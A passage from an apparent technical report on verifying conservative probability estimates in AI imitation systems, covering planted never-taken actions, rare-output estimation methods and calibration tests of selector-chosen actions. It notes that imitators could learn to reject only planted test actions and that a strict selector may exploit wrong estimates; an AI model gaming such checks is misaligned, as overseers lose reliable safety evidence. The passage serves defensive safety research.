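Kirsch tried to recover lost disagreement from one network by finding ten subsets of its weights that each classified digits well. These sub-networks disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks, but they were worse than the original network at recognizing unfamiliar images. For larger vision models, which average over different parts of an image, treating the parts as separate predictors gave mixed results. Sub-networks of one imitator would also share any error from its training data.

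### Planting actions that nobody would take

A developer can test for shared errors by adding actions that the demonstrator would almost certainly never take, giving them high utility scores, and counting how many keep a cautious estimate above a limit such as $10^{-6}$. LeBrun and colleagues came closest to doing this with their edited sentences, but they tested a single model with no penalty.

This test needs far less data than one based on demonstrations. If none of 3,000 randomly planted actions gets past the limit, the developer can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of such actions would. The arithmetic is the same as for demonstrations, but the developer is estimating how often the penalty fails across many bad actions, instead of how often a person takes one of them.

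The result applies only to actions like those in the test. In the earlier example, the 1,000 actions that fooled all five imitators made up 0.1% of the total, so a random test of 3,000 would include about three of them, and a selector could still find the others. A harder test would be to search for actions that all the imitators rate as plausible, then ask people which of those they would never take. The developer would have to keep the planted actions out of the training data, or the imitators could learn to reject only those actions.

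### Estimating very small output probabilities

An imitator can directly compute its probability for one specific text. Its total probability for a broad category, such as every message that reveals a password, is much harder to find because there are too many possible messages to add up their probabilities. Ordinary sampling needs about three billion draws for a 95% chance of seeing an event with probability $10^{-9}$.

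In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested two faster ways to estimate how often a random input leads a small language model to a particular output. Both beat ordinary sampling. The better one, importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the output more likely, samples them more often, and reduces each one's weight in proportion to how much it was oversampled. The other fits a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolates into its tail.

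*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also estimates how often random inputs make a particular token the model's top choice, but it applies rare-event sampling to the model's internal activations. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) applies rare-event sampling to complete texts and obtains much narrower error margins in the tails than direct sampling. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) tests a similar approach on ten open-weight models. Its estimates agreed closely with direct sampling wherever both could be run, but the paper doesn't claim they are accurate for much smaller probabilities.

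These methods measure how likely the imitator is to take an action, and that probability can be known precisely and still be 100,000 times too high. They can show that a system is more likely to take a category of harmful actions than a developer is willing to accept. To show that it is more likely to take them than people are, the developer still needs human data, which is subject to the same $3/n$ limit.

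### Checking the actions that the selector picks

Good average calibration provides little protection, because a strict selector may pick only the few actions whose estimates are wrong. A developer can instead test the estimates for the actions the selector picks.

1. Run the full system on new situations without carrying out its choices.
2. Record each chosen action and its cautious estimate.
3. Let the demonstrator decide in the same situations, without seeing the system's choices.
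4. Count how often the demonstrator takes the action that the system chose, and compare the count with the sum of the estimates.

If the estimates are lower bounds, the average number of times the demonstrator matches the system's choices should be at least the sum of the estimates. If that sum is 3 and there are no matches, the estimates are too high at the 95% confidence level. When the chosen actions have estimates of about $10^{-4}$, reaching a sum of 3 takes about 30,000 decisions. The test adds up predictions across situations that don't have to be alike, which avoids much of the problem of finding comparable demonstrations.

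The developer should group the choices by the size of their estimates and test each group separately. Otherwise a few common actions, whose estimates are large but safely below the true probabilities, could supply enough matches to hide a failure among the rare ones. Each group of rare actions needs its own large sample, which for estimates around $10^{-9}$ is again three billion decisions.

A quicker check is to show the demonstrator each chosen action afterwards and ask whether they would ever take it. People may misjudge their own behaviour, and their answers can't distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in a billion. But if the demonstrator says "never" to most of the rare actions the system chose, the developer has good reason to doubt the estimates long before they finish counting 30,000 decisions.
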